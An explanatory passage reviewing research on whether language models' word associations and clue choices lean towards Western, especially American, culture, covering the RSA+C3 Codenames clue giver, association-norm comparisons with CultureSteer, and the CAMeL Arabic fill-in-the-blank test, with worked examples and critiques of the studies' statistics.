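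Sometimes the target word itself is Western-centred, as with "leprechaun" and "centaur" among the board words of Shaikh and colleagues. Comparing several clues for the same target separates this cause from a poor choice of clue. Suppose "irish" leads 90% of Americans but only 40% of Indians to "leprechaun". If no other clue does better in India, the gap comes from the board, not the clue giver. If "fairy" would work for 60% of Indians, choosing "irish" lowers Indian guessers' success rate by 20 percentage points.

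*Global MMLU* (2024) examined a widely used exam for language models and found that 86.5% of its culturally sensitive questions were about Western culture. Of these Western questions, about 74% required knowledge of the United States and 8% required knowledge of Britain. A board with a similar mix of words would make almost any clue giver look Western-centred.

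## A clue giver that infers its partner's background

A British driver calls the storage space at the back of a car the "boot", but an American who hears "boot" is more likely to think of footwear. White and colleagues use this example to introduce RSA+C3 (Rational Speech Acts for Cross-Cultural Communication), a method for giving clues in Codenames Duet that tries to avoid such misunderstandings. The program uses the words its partner has picked so far to infer which of several groups the partner most resembles, without being told where the partner comes from. It then chooses its next clue to suit that group.

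### Choosing a clue by predicting the guess

Rational Speech Acts, or RSA, is a mathematical model of how a speaker chooses words that a listener will understand. It starts from a "literal listener", who matches words by similarity and does not ask why the speaker chose them. In the version that White and colleagues use, the probability that this listener picks the word w after the clue c is

L(w | c) = exp(sim(c, w)) ÷ (the sum of exp(sim(c, u)) over every word u left on the board)

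Here sim is the cosine similarity between two word vectors, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

The speaker tries out each possible clue on this imagined listener. For a target t, the score of a clue is

score(c) = ln L(t | c) − cost(c)

cost(c) = L(a | c) + δ × L(n | c)

where a is the word to avoid that the listener is most likely to pick, n is the likeliest neutral word, and δ sets how much neutral words count. White and colleagues got their best results with δ at 0.1. A low value makes sense, because a neutral word only ends the turn while a word to avoid loses the game.

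Suppose three words are left, with "car" as the target, "shoe" as a word to avoid and "tree" as neutral. The speaker is choosing between the clues "boot" and "garage". The similarities below are invented, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

| Listener | Clue | Similarity to car, shoe, tree | L(car) | L(shoe) | L(tree) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | boot | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.486 | 0.295 | 0.219 | −1.04 |
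| British | garage | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 | −1.10 |
| American | boot | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.275 | 0.500 | 0.225 | −1.82 |
| American | garage | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 | −1.10 |

In the first row, the penalty is 0.295 + 0.1 × 0.219, or 0.317. Subtracting it from the natural logarithm of 0.486, which is −0.72, gives a score of −1.04. "Boot" is the better clue for the British listener, and "garage" is clearly better for the American one.

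White and colleagues compare this speaker with a simpler "literal" clue giver, which picks the clue most similar to the target and ignores the rest of the board. The two can disagree even when the partner is British, since British people also associate "boot" with footwear. If the British listener's similarity between "boot" and "shoe" were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the score of "boot" would fall to −1.20 and the RSA speaker would switch to "garage". The literal clue giver would still choose "boot", because its similarity to the target is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for "garage".

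The probabilities are useful for picking the best clue, but they are not realistic success rates. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so the formula spreads the listener's probability across the words on the board, even when one fits the clue far better than the others. On a full board of 25 words, a clue with a similarity of 0.8 to the target and 0 to every other word would give the target a probability of only 8%.

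RSA also has a "rationality" setting, α, which works like temperature in reverse. White and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.5. But *Consistency Without Alignment* points out that α, like temperature, cannot change which option ranks first. By the published formula, a clue giver that always takes the top clue should therefore play the same way at any positive α, and any difference in win rates between values would be noise.

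### Matching the partner to a listener

Standard RSA assumes that the speaker knows how the listener connects words. A British speaker who relies on the British rows of the table will say "boot" to everyone. RSA+C3 instead stores several listeners, one for each group, and keeps a running match score for each. After the partner hears clue c and picks word g, the program updates the match score m of listener i:

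new m_i = β × old m_i + (1 − β) × L_i(g | c)

The setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly earlier guesses lose their influence. For the next clue, the program uses the listener with the highest match score.

Suppose both listeners start with a match score of 0.5 and β is 0.5. The program gives "biscuit" as a clue for "tea", and the partner picks "gravy", a neutral word. The British listener had given "gravy" a probability of 0.2 and the American listener 0.5, so their match scores become 0.35 and 0.50. The program now treats its partner as American and will give "garage" as a clue for "car".

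Inferring the partner's background depends on the partner making a mistake that reveals it without losing the game. A partner who hears "boot" and picks "shoe" has revealed a lot, but "shoe" was a word to avoid, so the game is over.

The clue giver also has few guesses to learn from. The human games that Shaikh and colleagues recorded lasted about ten turns on average, so each player gave about five clues. Suppose the clue giver starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. After the "gravy" guess alone, it would consider the partner 71% likely to be American. If each guess were only slightly more typical of Americans, with a probability of 0.30 for an American partner and 0.25 otherwise, it would take five guesses to reach the same 71%.

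Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, built a clue giver for the original Codenames that does use Bayes' rule. It keeps a probability for every possible partner and picks the clue with the best expected result across all of them, whereas RSA+C3 commits to a single listener. Given a 71% probability that its partner is American, it could still choose a clue that works reasonably well for both nationalities.

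### Listeners for different groups

White and colleagues built the listeners on GloVe, a public set of word vectors calculated from how often words appear together in text. They added a linear layer, which multiplies every vector by the same grid of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that each clue moves closer to the words a human guesser picked and further from the others on the board. Because all words share the same grid, moving "boot" towards "car" also shifts other words.

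They trained each listener only on games by one group of players, dividing the players by country, education, politics, age, gender, religion and whether English was their native language. The only country groups were "United States" and "foreign". The foreign group combines Canadians and Britons with Indians and Brazilians, so this split can't separate Western from non-Western associations. The data also had far too few British players to train the British listener in the "boot" example.

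A useful listener has to make the same mistakes as its group. The untrained GloVe vectors picked the clue giver's intended target more often than human guessers did, and training on human guesses often lowered that rate. White and colleagues therefore tested how often each listener picked the same word as a human guesser whose games were not in its training data.

| Guessers tested | Number of guesses | Untrained GloVe | Listener trained on other groups | Listener trained on the same group |
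|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 335 | 43.0% | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| Foreign | 184 | 42.4% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| High school or associate degree | 88 | 48.9% | 51.1% | 58.0% |
| Bachelor's degree | 289 | 42.2% | 56.1% | 60.6% |
| Graduate degree | 142 | 40.1% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Under 30 | 188 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 57.5% |
| Over 30 | 331 | 43.5% | 60.4% | 59.8% |

The numbers of guesses are not in the paper, but they are the ones that fit its percentages, and they add up to 519 for each way of dividing the players.

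Most of the improvement over GloVe came from training on human games, regardless of who played them. Matching the country added 5.4 percentage points for Americans and 3.8 for foreign players. Part of the American gain may reflect the amount of data, since the foreign listener probably had fewer games to learn from. The gain for foreign players is more convincing in this respect, because their own listener did better despite probably having less data. But that gain is only seven of 184 guesses, which could easily be chance. For both age groups, the listener trained on the other group did slightly better.

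A single listener trained on everybody's games matched 314 of the 519 guesses (60.5%). The two country listeners, each tested on its own group, matched 315 in total, and the three education listeners matched 311. With this little data, knowing a player's group helped no more than having extra games from other people.

### Results in simulated games

For the games, White and colleagues compared education groups instead of countries because education had shown the largest differences. Programs played both the clue giver and the guesser. One guesser was the listener trained on data from people with a high school or associate degree. The other was Llama 2 7B, a small language model given a plain prompt, which stood in for a partner from an unknown culture.

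Three kinds of clue giver played with these guessers: a literal one, RSA with one fixed listener, and RSA+C3 with several listeners. Each clue had one target. All the clue givers played the same boards, so none could win more often by drawing easier ones. The main text describes 100 boards, while the appendix gives 100 games with the Llama guesser and 1,000 with the high-school guesser.

With both guessers, RSA won significantly more games than the literal clue giver, and RSA+C3 had the highest win rate. With the high-school guesser, the best RSA+C3 clue giver had only the bachelor's and graduate listeners. Neither came from its partner's group, but switching between them worked better than using either one throughout. With the Llama guesser, the best clue giver had all three education listeners. Every clue giver won less than a quarter of its games with Llama. At a win rate of 20%, chance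 typically moves the result of 100 games by about four percentage points, so small differences in the Llama results are weak evidence that one clue giver is better than another.

White and colleagues conclude that the program infers its partner's background. The higher win rates are consistent with that, but they could also come from varying the clues. A program that switches listeners after a poor guess gives different clues, which may succeed even if the new listener suits the partner no better. The paper doesn't compare RSA+C3 with a clue giver that switches listeners at random, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

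The examples of failed clues also raise doubts about what the groups represent. A "graduate" clue giver offered "chemical" for "compound", and the "high school" guesser picked "poison". The clue "program" for "code" led the same guesser to "degree". White and colleagues attribute the second mistake to a difference in which topics come to mind first. But a "graduate" guesser choosing "degree" would be just as easy to explain, since people with graduate degrees have spent more time in degree programs. Both wrong guesses lost the game immediately, so RSA+C3 could have prevented them only by learning enough on earlier turns.

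### Guesses as evidence, and the risk of stereotyping

Sorting people into cultural groups risks stereotyping them. White and colleagues warn that relying heavily on demographics can lead to stereotyped associations and harmful assumptions. They would like future systems to let both players update their picture of each other as they interact.

RSA+C3 avoids part of the problem because it relies on the partner's guesses. For example, an Indian player who grew up in Ohio might pick "pancake" after the clue "stack". A program that knows only the player's nationality would expect "queue" and might avoid "stack" in future. RSA+C3 would treat the guess as evidence for its American listener. If the player's later guesses fitted a different listener better, it would switch to that one.

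However, RSA+C3 still gets its groups from training. It has to treat each partner as a typical member of one group, even someone whose associations are partly American and partly Indian. It may also infer a label, such as "Catholic" or "conservative", that the partner never chose to share.

A clue giver can learn from guesses without either problem. The possible partners in the program by Bills and colleagues have no demographic labels and differ only in which word vectors they use. The program started with four sets of vectors and then played with guessers that used four others. The version that allowed for some randomness in each guess won 87% of these games on average, compared with 72% for the best clue giver that assumed one fixed partner. With guessers that used the original four sets, allowing for randomness lowered the program's win rate to 86%, below the fixed clue giver's 93%. *Adapting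 to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) describes an earlier program that also needs no information about its teammate in advance. It learns during play which of its built-in experts suits the teammate, and often does nearly as well as the best expert.

Adapting to a partner is harder for the guesser than for the clue giver. When Bills and colleagues built guessers that tried to identify an unfamiliar clue giver, the best won 53% of games, compared with 71% for the best fixed guesser. They suggest that the guesser has to learn about both the board and the clue giver from each clue, which leaves less evidence about the clue giver. All their players were programs, so none of these results shows how quickly a clue giver could learn about a human partner.

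### How language models choose clues without this help

A chatbot has no separate listener model unless someone builds one around it. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) tests whether language models still choose clues as an RSA speaker would. In its task, a model knows a hidden pair of objects and has to identify it for a partner who sees 100 possible pairs. The model can only send one description from a fixed list. For "grapefruit" and "faucet", the description that fits best is "about the size of a football", but it also fits many other objects. An RSA speaker would instead send "about the size of a chicken egg", which describes the pair less well but narrows the choice down more.

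The paper scores each choice by how well it singles out the pair, and the RSA speaker's choice scores 1. Always sending the best-fitting description scores 0.69 on average, and choosing at random scores 0.46. Seven small open models, each scored in three ways, got between 0.46 and 0.67. Eight of these 21 results were indistinguishable from random choice. A simple comparison of word vectors scored 0.64, better than 15 of the 21. These results cover only descriptions of size, because the models' choices did not reliably depend on the objects in the other three categories.

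Adding an RSA speaker lowered the score here, from 0.59 to 0.51 with the Small World of Words association norms and from 0.65 to 0.47 with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested RSA in a game where the clue has to convey a number on a scale, such as "early winter" for 75 between hot and cold. There, RSA gave significantly better clues than asking a model directly or having it reason step by step. A likely reason for the difference is that an RSA speaker chooses clues using a model of the listener, so it chooses the wrong clue when that model connects words differently from the real listener. The people in the Wavelength study all lived in the United States, so it did not test whether RSA helps when the partner comes from elsewhere.

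Larger models can adapt to a partner's knowledge when told about it. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had models play a picture game in which a good clue is one that only some players understand. Two players received the same set of stories. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were told that another player had read the stories too, 96% and 93% of their clues, respectively, referred to the stories. When the models had to infer this from the previous three rounds, their reasoning rarely showed awareness of it, scoring 5% for Gemini and 10% for GPT-5. Gemini still referred to the stories in 83% of its clues, apparently because they were in its prompt. GPT-5 did so in only 20%, and its average score for giving clues fell from 4.8 points a game to 1.2.

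## Comparing model associations with human norms from four populations

A clue giver such as RSA+C3 needs a record of how each group connects words. The Codenames games had too few players from outside the United States to provide one, but association norms have many more respondents. Dai and colleagues used these norms to conclude that two models lean towards Western, and especially American, associations by default. Their data are better evidence of a gap between the United States and China than of one between the United States and Britain, but the comparison with China does not separate the effects of culture from those of language.

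### How volunteers build the norms

The Small World of Words collects associations in 20 languages. Visitors to its website see one cue at a time and type the first three words that come to mind. They can skip a cue they don't know, or stop after one or two answers. The English norms cover 12,282 cues, with 100 people responding to each, and the Mandarin norms cover 10,192 cues, with more than two million responses.

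*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) reports responses to 5,877 cues, with 55 people per cue. Over 13 years, the researchers recruited volunteers through radio interviews, newspaper articles, advertisements on public transport and university lectures. Each person responded to 14 to 18 cues. The researchers dropped about 8% of participants, mostly people who had left more than 60% of their answers blank or marked the cues as unknown.

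Volunteers do not represent a country's whole population. In the German norms, 71% of participants were women. Of those who gave their education, 65% had a degree, compared with 33% of adults in Germany. The norms also combine responses from Germany, Switzerland, Austria and other German-speaking places.

The English norms combine answers from different countries too, but they record where each person comes from, so researchers can separate them. Dai and colleagues divided the English answers into three groups: the United States, Britain, and Oceania (Australia and New Zealand). The Mandarin norms supplied a fourth group, China.

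### How the test scores a model

Dai and colleagues took 881 cues that exist in both English and Chinese, such as "bee", "brick", "tax" and "ghost", from the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, which lists words for the same basic concepts in many languages. For each cue and group, they sorted the human responses from most to least common. Larger groups give a greater number of different responses, so the researchers cut the four lists for each cue to the length of the shortest, which left an average of about 14 words per list.

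The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models from 2024. The prompt was "When [cue] is mentioned, people often think of the following words:", in English for the first three groups and in Chinese for China. They ranked candidate words by the probability the model gave each one instead of collecting its answers, which avoids the effect of temperature on the words a model writes.

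A model may start with filler such as "I think", so they looked for each candidate anywhere in a short window after the prompt. If a word consists of t tokens, its score is

score = the highest value, over all starting positions, of (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t) ÷ t

where p₁ is the probability of its first token at that position, p₂ the probability of its second token at the next position, and so on.

Averaging token probabilities can rank a word the model would never write above one it could. For example, a two-token word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0 scores 0.3, which beats a one-token word with a probability of 0.2. This could affect Chinese and English differently, because models do not split words in the same way in both languages.

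The last step compares the model's ranking with the human list. Recall at K is the share of the human responses that appear among the model's top K words:

R@K = human responses in the model's top K ÷ N

where N is the number of human responses on the list. This treats a response that half the group gave the same as one that a single person gave. Dai and colleagues therefore also use position-weighted recall, in which the response at position i on the human list has a weight of 1/i:

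PWR@K = (sum of 1/i over the human responses in the model's top K) ÷ (sum of 1/i over all N)

Suppose the five most common responses to "red" are "blue", "color", "anger", "green" and "yellow", in that order. The model's top ten includes only two of these, "blue" and "anger". Recall is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40. Weighted recall is (1 + 1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 0.58, which is higher because "blue", the most common response, has the most weight.

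### Default scores for the four groups

The table gives weighted recall at K = 10, as a percentage, for prompts that name no culture. The number of people per cue comes from dividing the paper's participant counts by 881, so it is approximate.

| Group | People per cue | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 29.3 | 26.2 |
| Britain | 9 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Oceania | 8 | 23.3 | 21.4 |
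| China | 37 | 18.4 | 17.2 |

All the scores are low. On a list of 14 words, the most common response accounts for 31% of the weight. A model that matched only that response for each cue would outscore both tested models on all four lists.

Both models' word associations are closest to those of Americans, followed by those of Britons, Oceanians and Chinese. Dai and colleagues found the same order when they used the top 3, 5 or 20 words instead of the top 10. These results add less support than independent tests would, because the top 20 words include the top 10 and all the scores use the same human lists.

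The three English-speaking groups also share a prompt, so the model gives each cue one set of probabilities, which the researchers compare with three human lists. Any difference among the three scores has to come from the lists, which differ in quality as well as in culture.

### How small samples could produce the order

Among the English-speaking groups, scores rise with sample size. Suppose Americans and Britons had the same associations, and 10% of people in each country would give a certain answer to a cue. The chance that nobody gives that answer is about 0.2% in a sample of 59 Americans, but 39% in a sample of nine Britons. If no Briton in the sample gave it, it would be missing from the British list, and a word that only one person thought of might take its place. A model that reproduces the common associations would then score lower on the British list, even though the two countries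 have the same associations.

With nine people giving up to three answers each, a list of about 14 words is based on at most 27 answers. Many of the words probably come from one person each, so their order is arbitrary, but weighted recall still gives the fourth word twice the weight of the eighth.

Anyone with the data could check how much this matters by picking eight Americans at random for each cue, building the American list from their answers alone, scoring the models again, and repeating the process many times. If the American score fell to between 23 and 25, the lead over Britain and Oceania would be noise. If it stayed near 29, the models' associations would be more American than British.

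Researchers could also measure the gap that real Americans produce, as a baseline for the models. They could set aside some of the American respondents, rank words by how many of them gave each one, and score that ranking against equally large groups of Britons, Oceanians and the remaining Americans. If the set-aside Americans scored only two points higher on the American list than on the British one, a four-point gap for a model would be surprisingly large. If they scored 15 points higher, a four-point gap would suggest that the model's associations are fairly mixed.

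The Chinese lists draw on about four times as many people as the British ones, so sample size does not explain why China comes last.

### Chinese culture or Chinese language

For China, the prompt, the candidate words and the human responses were all in Chinese, so a low score could mean that a model's associations are Western or that the model is worse at Chinese.

To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues translated the Chinese responses into English and used the English prompt. Llama's score fell from 18.4 to 15.6 and Qwen's from 17.2 to 10.3. The researchers concluded that culture rather than language explains the low scores in the main test. But translation can lower a score by itself. For example, one Chinese response to the word for "country" is a single word meaning "wealthy and powerful". Neither an English speaker in a word association test nor a model completing an English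 sentence is likely to produce that phrase. Such losses could hide any benefit of working in English.

The language of the prompt is also a cultural hint. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested how four recent models judge everyday behaviour in 16 societies. All four models' judgements varied less between societies than the survey answers of people living there. Prompting in the local language instead of English recovered from 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 69% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the missing variation. Similarly, the Chinese prompt may have pushed Llama and Qwen towards Chinese associations. If so, the main test understates how Western their default associations are for people who write in English.

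Another study, *ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2025), compared versions of the same two models on American and Chinese norms. Each model wrote a list of associations, and the study measured how much its first five overlapped with the most common human ones.

| | American norms | Chinese norms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 48% |

Both models did better on the American norms than on the Chinese ones, in line with Dai and colleagues. But the gap is 49 points for Llama and only 15 for Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Chinese associations were simply harder to predict, the two models should have lost about the same amount, so the difference suggests that training matters a great deal. More Chinese training text would improve a model's Chinese and also teach it more about what Chinese people associate with a word, so this comparison can't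 separate the effect of language from that of culture.

Whether the United States leads China also depends on the metric. Dai and colleagues repeated their analysis with discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for search results that gives more credit to matches the model ranks high. The value of a match also falls in even steps down the human list, whereas with weighted recall it halves from the first response to the second. The researchers report that the two metrics agree, but for Qwen, discounted cumulative gain puts China ahead of the United States, by 1.26 to 1.23 at K = 10 and by 1.58 to 1.51 at K = 20. Britain and Oceania score almost the same at every K. One possible reason China does better on this metric is that Qwen finds many of the less common Chinese responses but misses some of the top ones.

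These figures may contain a mistake, because the row for the original Qwen is almost identical to the row for a version that other researchers had trained on survey data, while weighted recall differs clearly between the two versions. Whichever version the figures belong to, they conflict with weighted recall, which puts the United States well ahead of China for both.

Norms in other European languages could help separate the effects of language and culture. Researchers could run the test in German, where the norms have 55 people per cue, and in Dutch. If the models did as badly in German as in Chinese, the language would be the likely problem. If they did almost as well in German as in English, that would suggest a Western default, though the large amount of German text they have seen could also explain the result. The survey by Garimella and colleagues allows a more direct comparison of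 cultures, because its American and Indian respondents all answered in English.

Without such tests, "Western" is too broad a label for what Dai and colleagues found. Three of their four groups are English speakers from the West, and the fourth is from outside it. Their scores do not show whether the models' associations are closer to a French person's than to a Chinese person's, or how well they would match those of people in India, Nigeria or Brazil.

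### CultureSteer, a remedy that widens the gap

Dai and colleagues also built a remedy, CultureSteer, which has two parts. The first is fine-tuning on human responses to 70% of the cues, with the rest held back for testing. The second is a grid of numbers, or matrix, for each of the four groups. Before a model scores possible next words, it represents the text so far as a vector h. CultureSteer replaces this with

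h + 0.001 × hW

where W is the matrix for the chosen group. The user selects the group with a switch, so the prompt does not need to mention it.

Weighted recall at K = 10:

| Model and group | No culture named | Culture named in the prompt | Fine-tuned, no matrix | Full CultureSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, United States | 29.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama, Britain | 25.0 | 39.9 | 48.9 | 51.5 |
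| Llama, Oceania | 23.3 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Llama, China | 18.4 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen, United States | 26.2 | 39.1 | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen, Britain | 22.1 | 30.6 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen, Oceania | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen, China | 17.2 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 44.9 |

CultureSteer raised every score by more than naming the culture did, but it also left the groups' scores further apart, which an average would not show. Llama's gap between the United States and China grew from 11 points to 40, and Qwen's from 9 to 15.

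Most of the improvement has little to do with telling cultures apart. Llama gained 38 points on the American list, and 35 of them came from fine-tuning without the matrix, probably because the model learned what kind of word people give in an association test. The matrix mattered much more for Qwen in Chinese, where it accounted for 11 of the 28 points gained. The researchers also deliberately used the wrong matrix. Llama scored 64.5 on the American list with the British matrix and 64.4 with the Chinese one, the same as with no matrix. This is odd if the matrices capture culture, because British associations should predict American ones better than Chinese associations do.

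The results for Britain are another reason to suspect noise in the smaller samples. Llama's gap between the United States and Britain grew from 4 points to 16 after training. If the model had scored lower on British associations only because its default was American, training it on British answers and switching on the British matrix should have narrowed the gap. A list with many one-off answers would widen it, because training can't teach a model to predict them. The model also had fewer British answers to learn from, which may explain part of the increase.

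The column for named cultures gives reason to doubt the default scores. Llama's American score rose from 29 to 49 when the prompt gave it an American background, which should have changed little if its default were already American. The longer prompt also described the task and told the model to give the associated word directly, which may explain most of the increase. If so, the default scores partly measure how well a model handles a vague prompt. A fair comparison would use the same task instructions with and without the line about culture.

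When the prompt named the culture, Qwen's score for China overtook its scores for Britain and Oceania. Llama gained only 5 points in Chinese from the prompt and 9 from CultureSteer. Llama can learn Chinese associations, however. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Mandarin norms, its overlap with Chinese responses rose from 26% to 69%, the same as Qwen's. They trained on about 8,000 Chinese cues, while Dai and colleagues had only about 600, so too few examples probably explain the weak CultureSteer result.

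Training on word associations also changed the models' performance on other tasks. On BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different countries, CultureSteer raised Llama's score for China from 41.7 to 47.9 and its score for the United States from 46.3 to 50.5. On World Values Survey questions, Llama matched Chinese answers more often than before, but its score for matching American answers fell from 53.6 to 51.1.

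### Norms made by models

Researchers can study default associations using existing data. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave the English cues of the Small World of Words to three models: Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. Each model received each cue 100 times and gave three responses every time, to match the 100 people per cue in the human norms. The prompt named no country, so the responses, more than three million per model, are default output.

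The people in the human norms gave about 117,000 different responses, compared with 105,000 from Llama, 41,000 from Mistral and 15,000 from Haiku. These totals are hard to interpret because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature they used for the models. Trials by Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that it was not the usual setting of 1.

Anyone using the data for clues would also need to filter it, because Mistral often answered with words from the instructions, such as "input" and "output". The cleaning program changed British spellings to American ones, which removes one sign of which variety of English a model uses. The prompt included the sample answer "water, beach, sun" for "sea", which may steer models towards the associations of a holidaymaker rather than those of someone who fishes for a living.

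Abramski and colleagues used the dataset to look for gender stereotypes. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) also studied gender, using existing collections of human and model associations, and found that both people and models gave more male-associated responses to abstract words. A study of culture could use the same method, but split the human answers by country and include equal numbers of people from each.

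Without that split, the norms can make an American default look like ordinary human behaviour. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how typical a model's answers are by taking the share of people who gave each answer, subtracting the average share for all the human responses to that cue, and dividing by the standard deviation. At temperature 1, Qwen2.5-32B averages 2.56 on this scale, well above the 1.67 for people's own answers. Its answers are therefore very popular, but in a pool of people about half of whom are American. If 50 of the 100 people responding to a cue are American and nine are British, an answer given by 40% of the Americans and nobody else has a share of 20%, while one given by 40% of the Britons and nobody else has a share of about 4%. A model that always gave the American answer would look highly typical, even though a British guesser might not understand its clues.

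Qwen's typicality also varies more than three times as much from cue to cue as people's does. For some cues, all three models in the study mostly gave answers that few people share. An average over hundreds of cues hides these cases, which are among the first to examine when looking for poor clues.

### How much associations differ between languages

Liu and colleagues give the example of the cue "red", to which Americans respond with "danger", "stop" or "anger" and Chinese people with "happiness", "celebration" or "luck". They also cite earlier work in which "green" leads to "envy" in the United States and "hat" in China, where wearing a green hat means having an unfaithful spouse. As a clue for "green", "envy" works well if the guesser is American, while "hat" would make sense to many Chinese guessers and few others.

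Such memorable examples may not be common. Aeschbach and colleagues added up the responses to all cues in each of six languages and listed the ten most frequent. "Money" is in all six lists, and "water" and "work" are each in five. The English list shares eight words with the German list, six with the Spanish list from Argentina and Uruguay, five with the Dutch, and four each with the Slovene and the Mandarin. On this measure, English speakers have no more in common with Slovene speakers than with Mandarin speakers, which does not fit a simple division between Western and non-Western populations.

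The researchers also treated the norms in five of the languages as networks, linking each cue to the words it brings to mind. The networks had similar numbers of links and similarly short paths between words, which Aeschbach and colleagues see as a sign of a strong universal component.

Neither result shows how many individual cues differ. People could give "money" mainly in response to "bank" in one language and "New Year" in another, and it would still be near the top of both lists. Two networks can also have the same shape but different links. The 1961 comparison of four European languages is more informative because it compared them cue by cue, and it found matches in almost half the cases. Many of the mismatches may have reflected language more than culture, for example where a set phrase exists in only one of the two languages being compared.

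If only some cues differ, an average score is a poor guide to how a clue giver would perform. Suppose one cue in ten has different associations in Britain and the United States, and a model scores 40 points lower for Britain on those cues and the same on all others. The average gap is 4 points, about what Dai and colleagues found for Llama. A model that scored 4 points lower for Britain on every cue would have the same average gap, but British players would hardly notice it, whereas the first model would regularly give them clues that made no sense.

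The choice of cues also affects the average. Dai and colleagues used words for basic concepts that exist in both English and Chinese, which leaves out most dishes, festivals, sports and brands. Their test may therefore understate how much associations differ in a game that includes such words. It also has very few cues on some subjects where differences seem likely. Only 11 of the 881 cues are about religion, and about three of those were left for testing after the training split.

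## Filling a blank with a local or a Western name

Fill-in-the-blank tests cover dishes, first names and towns, which are mostly missing from the cues that Dai and colleagues used. For example, researchers remove a dish from a sentence and compare the probabilities that a model gives to local and Western dishes in its place. They call the items they compare entities, meaning named or culturally specific things. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built CAMeL, a test of this kind for Arabic, in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, and later work extended it to nine Asian languages.

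### How CAMeL scores a model

CAMeL has 20,368 entities of eight types: people's names, dishes, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, football clubs and places of worship. The researchers took them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from Arabic web pages, where they searched for phrases such as "sister named" and collected the words that followed. Two students who are native Arabic speakers sorted the web results by culture and discarded those that were neither Arab nor Western.

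The 628 sentences come from posts on Twitter, now X. In 250, the context calls for an Arab entity, as when someone praises their own Arab cooking and names the dish they made that day. The other 378 are neutral, as when someone complains about the worst thing they ever ate.

The Cultural Bias Score, or CBS, compares every Arab entity with every Western entity of the same type. For one sentence,

CBS = pairs in which the Western entity has the higher probability ÷ (N × M)

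where N is the number of Arab entities and M the number of Western ones. The researchers drew 50 of each at random, which gives 2,500 pairs, and averaged the results over all sentences. A model that always prefers the Arab entity scores 0%, one that always prefers the Western entity scores 100%, and one that chooses at random scores about 50%.

In a talk on the study, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2024) used a sentence that begins "After Maghrib prayer I'm going with friends to drink". Maghrib is the Muslim sunset prayer, so an alcoholic drink is a poor fit, yet the models' suggestions included wine, whisky and tequila as well as coffee and hibiscus. Suppose a model gives these drinks the following invented probabilities:

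| Drink | Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | Arab | 8% | 8% |
| hibiscus | Arab | 2% | 2% |
| wine | Western | 5% | 10% |
| whisky | Western | 3% | 1% |
| tequila | Western | 1% | 1% |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. In model A, wine and whisky both beat hibiscus, and no Western drink beats coffee, so the score is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. In model B, wine beats both Arab drinks and the other two Western drinks beat neither, which also gives 33%. But model A's most likely answer is coffee and model B's is wine, so a clue giver that always takes its top candidate would behave quite differently in the two cases despite the equal scores.

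Two details of the method affect the results. Many entities consist of several tokens, and CAMeL averages the tokens' probabilities, which has the same drawback as in the test by Dai and colleagues. Also, GPT-type models predict a word only from the text before it. In a sentence about dinner in "[blank], one of the most beautiful Arab cities", the word "Arab" comes after the blank, so it could not affect the prediction. The researchers therefore rewrote some sentences to put the reference to Arab culture first.

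### Scores close to a coin toss

The researchers scored 22 models, counting different sizes and variants separately. The table gives average CBS for eight of them, as a percentage.

| Model | Training | Arab context | Neutral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 large | Arabic only | 45.5 | 46.1 |
| ARBERT | Arabic only | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic only | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | 51.2 | 51.8 |
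| AceGPT | Llama 2 with extra Arabic training | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| XLM-R large | many languages | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | not disclosed | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| BLOOM | 46 languages | 63.5 | 61.7 |

Naous, Ryan and colleagues conclude that models prefer Western entities even when the context is Arab. That is true of BLOOM and GPT-3.5, but eight of the 22 models scored below 50%, meaning they chose the Arab entity slightly more often than the Western one. The scores are better evidence that the models ignored the context. Ideally, a model would score near zero on the Arab sentences, but none scored more than about three points lower on them than on the neutral ones, and five scored higher. This comparison is approximate because the two sets contain different sentences.

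Training only on Arabic did not solve the problem. The researchers suspect this is because much Arabic text is about Western subjects. To check, they built simple word-sequence models from six collections of Arabic text. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western, followed by those built from international news and web pages. The models built from local news and tweets scored as the least Western.

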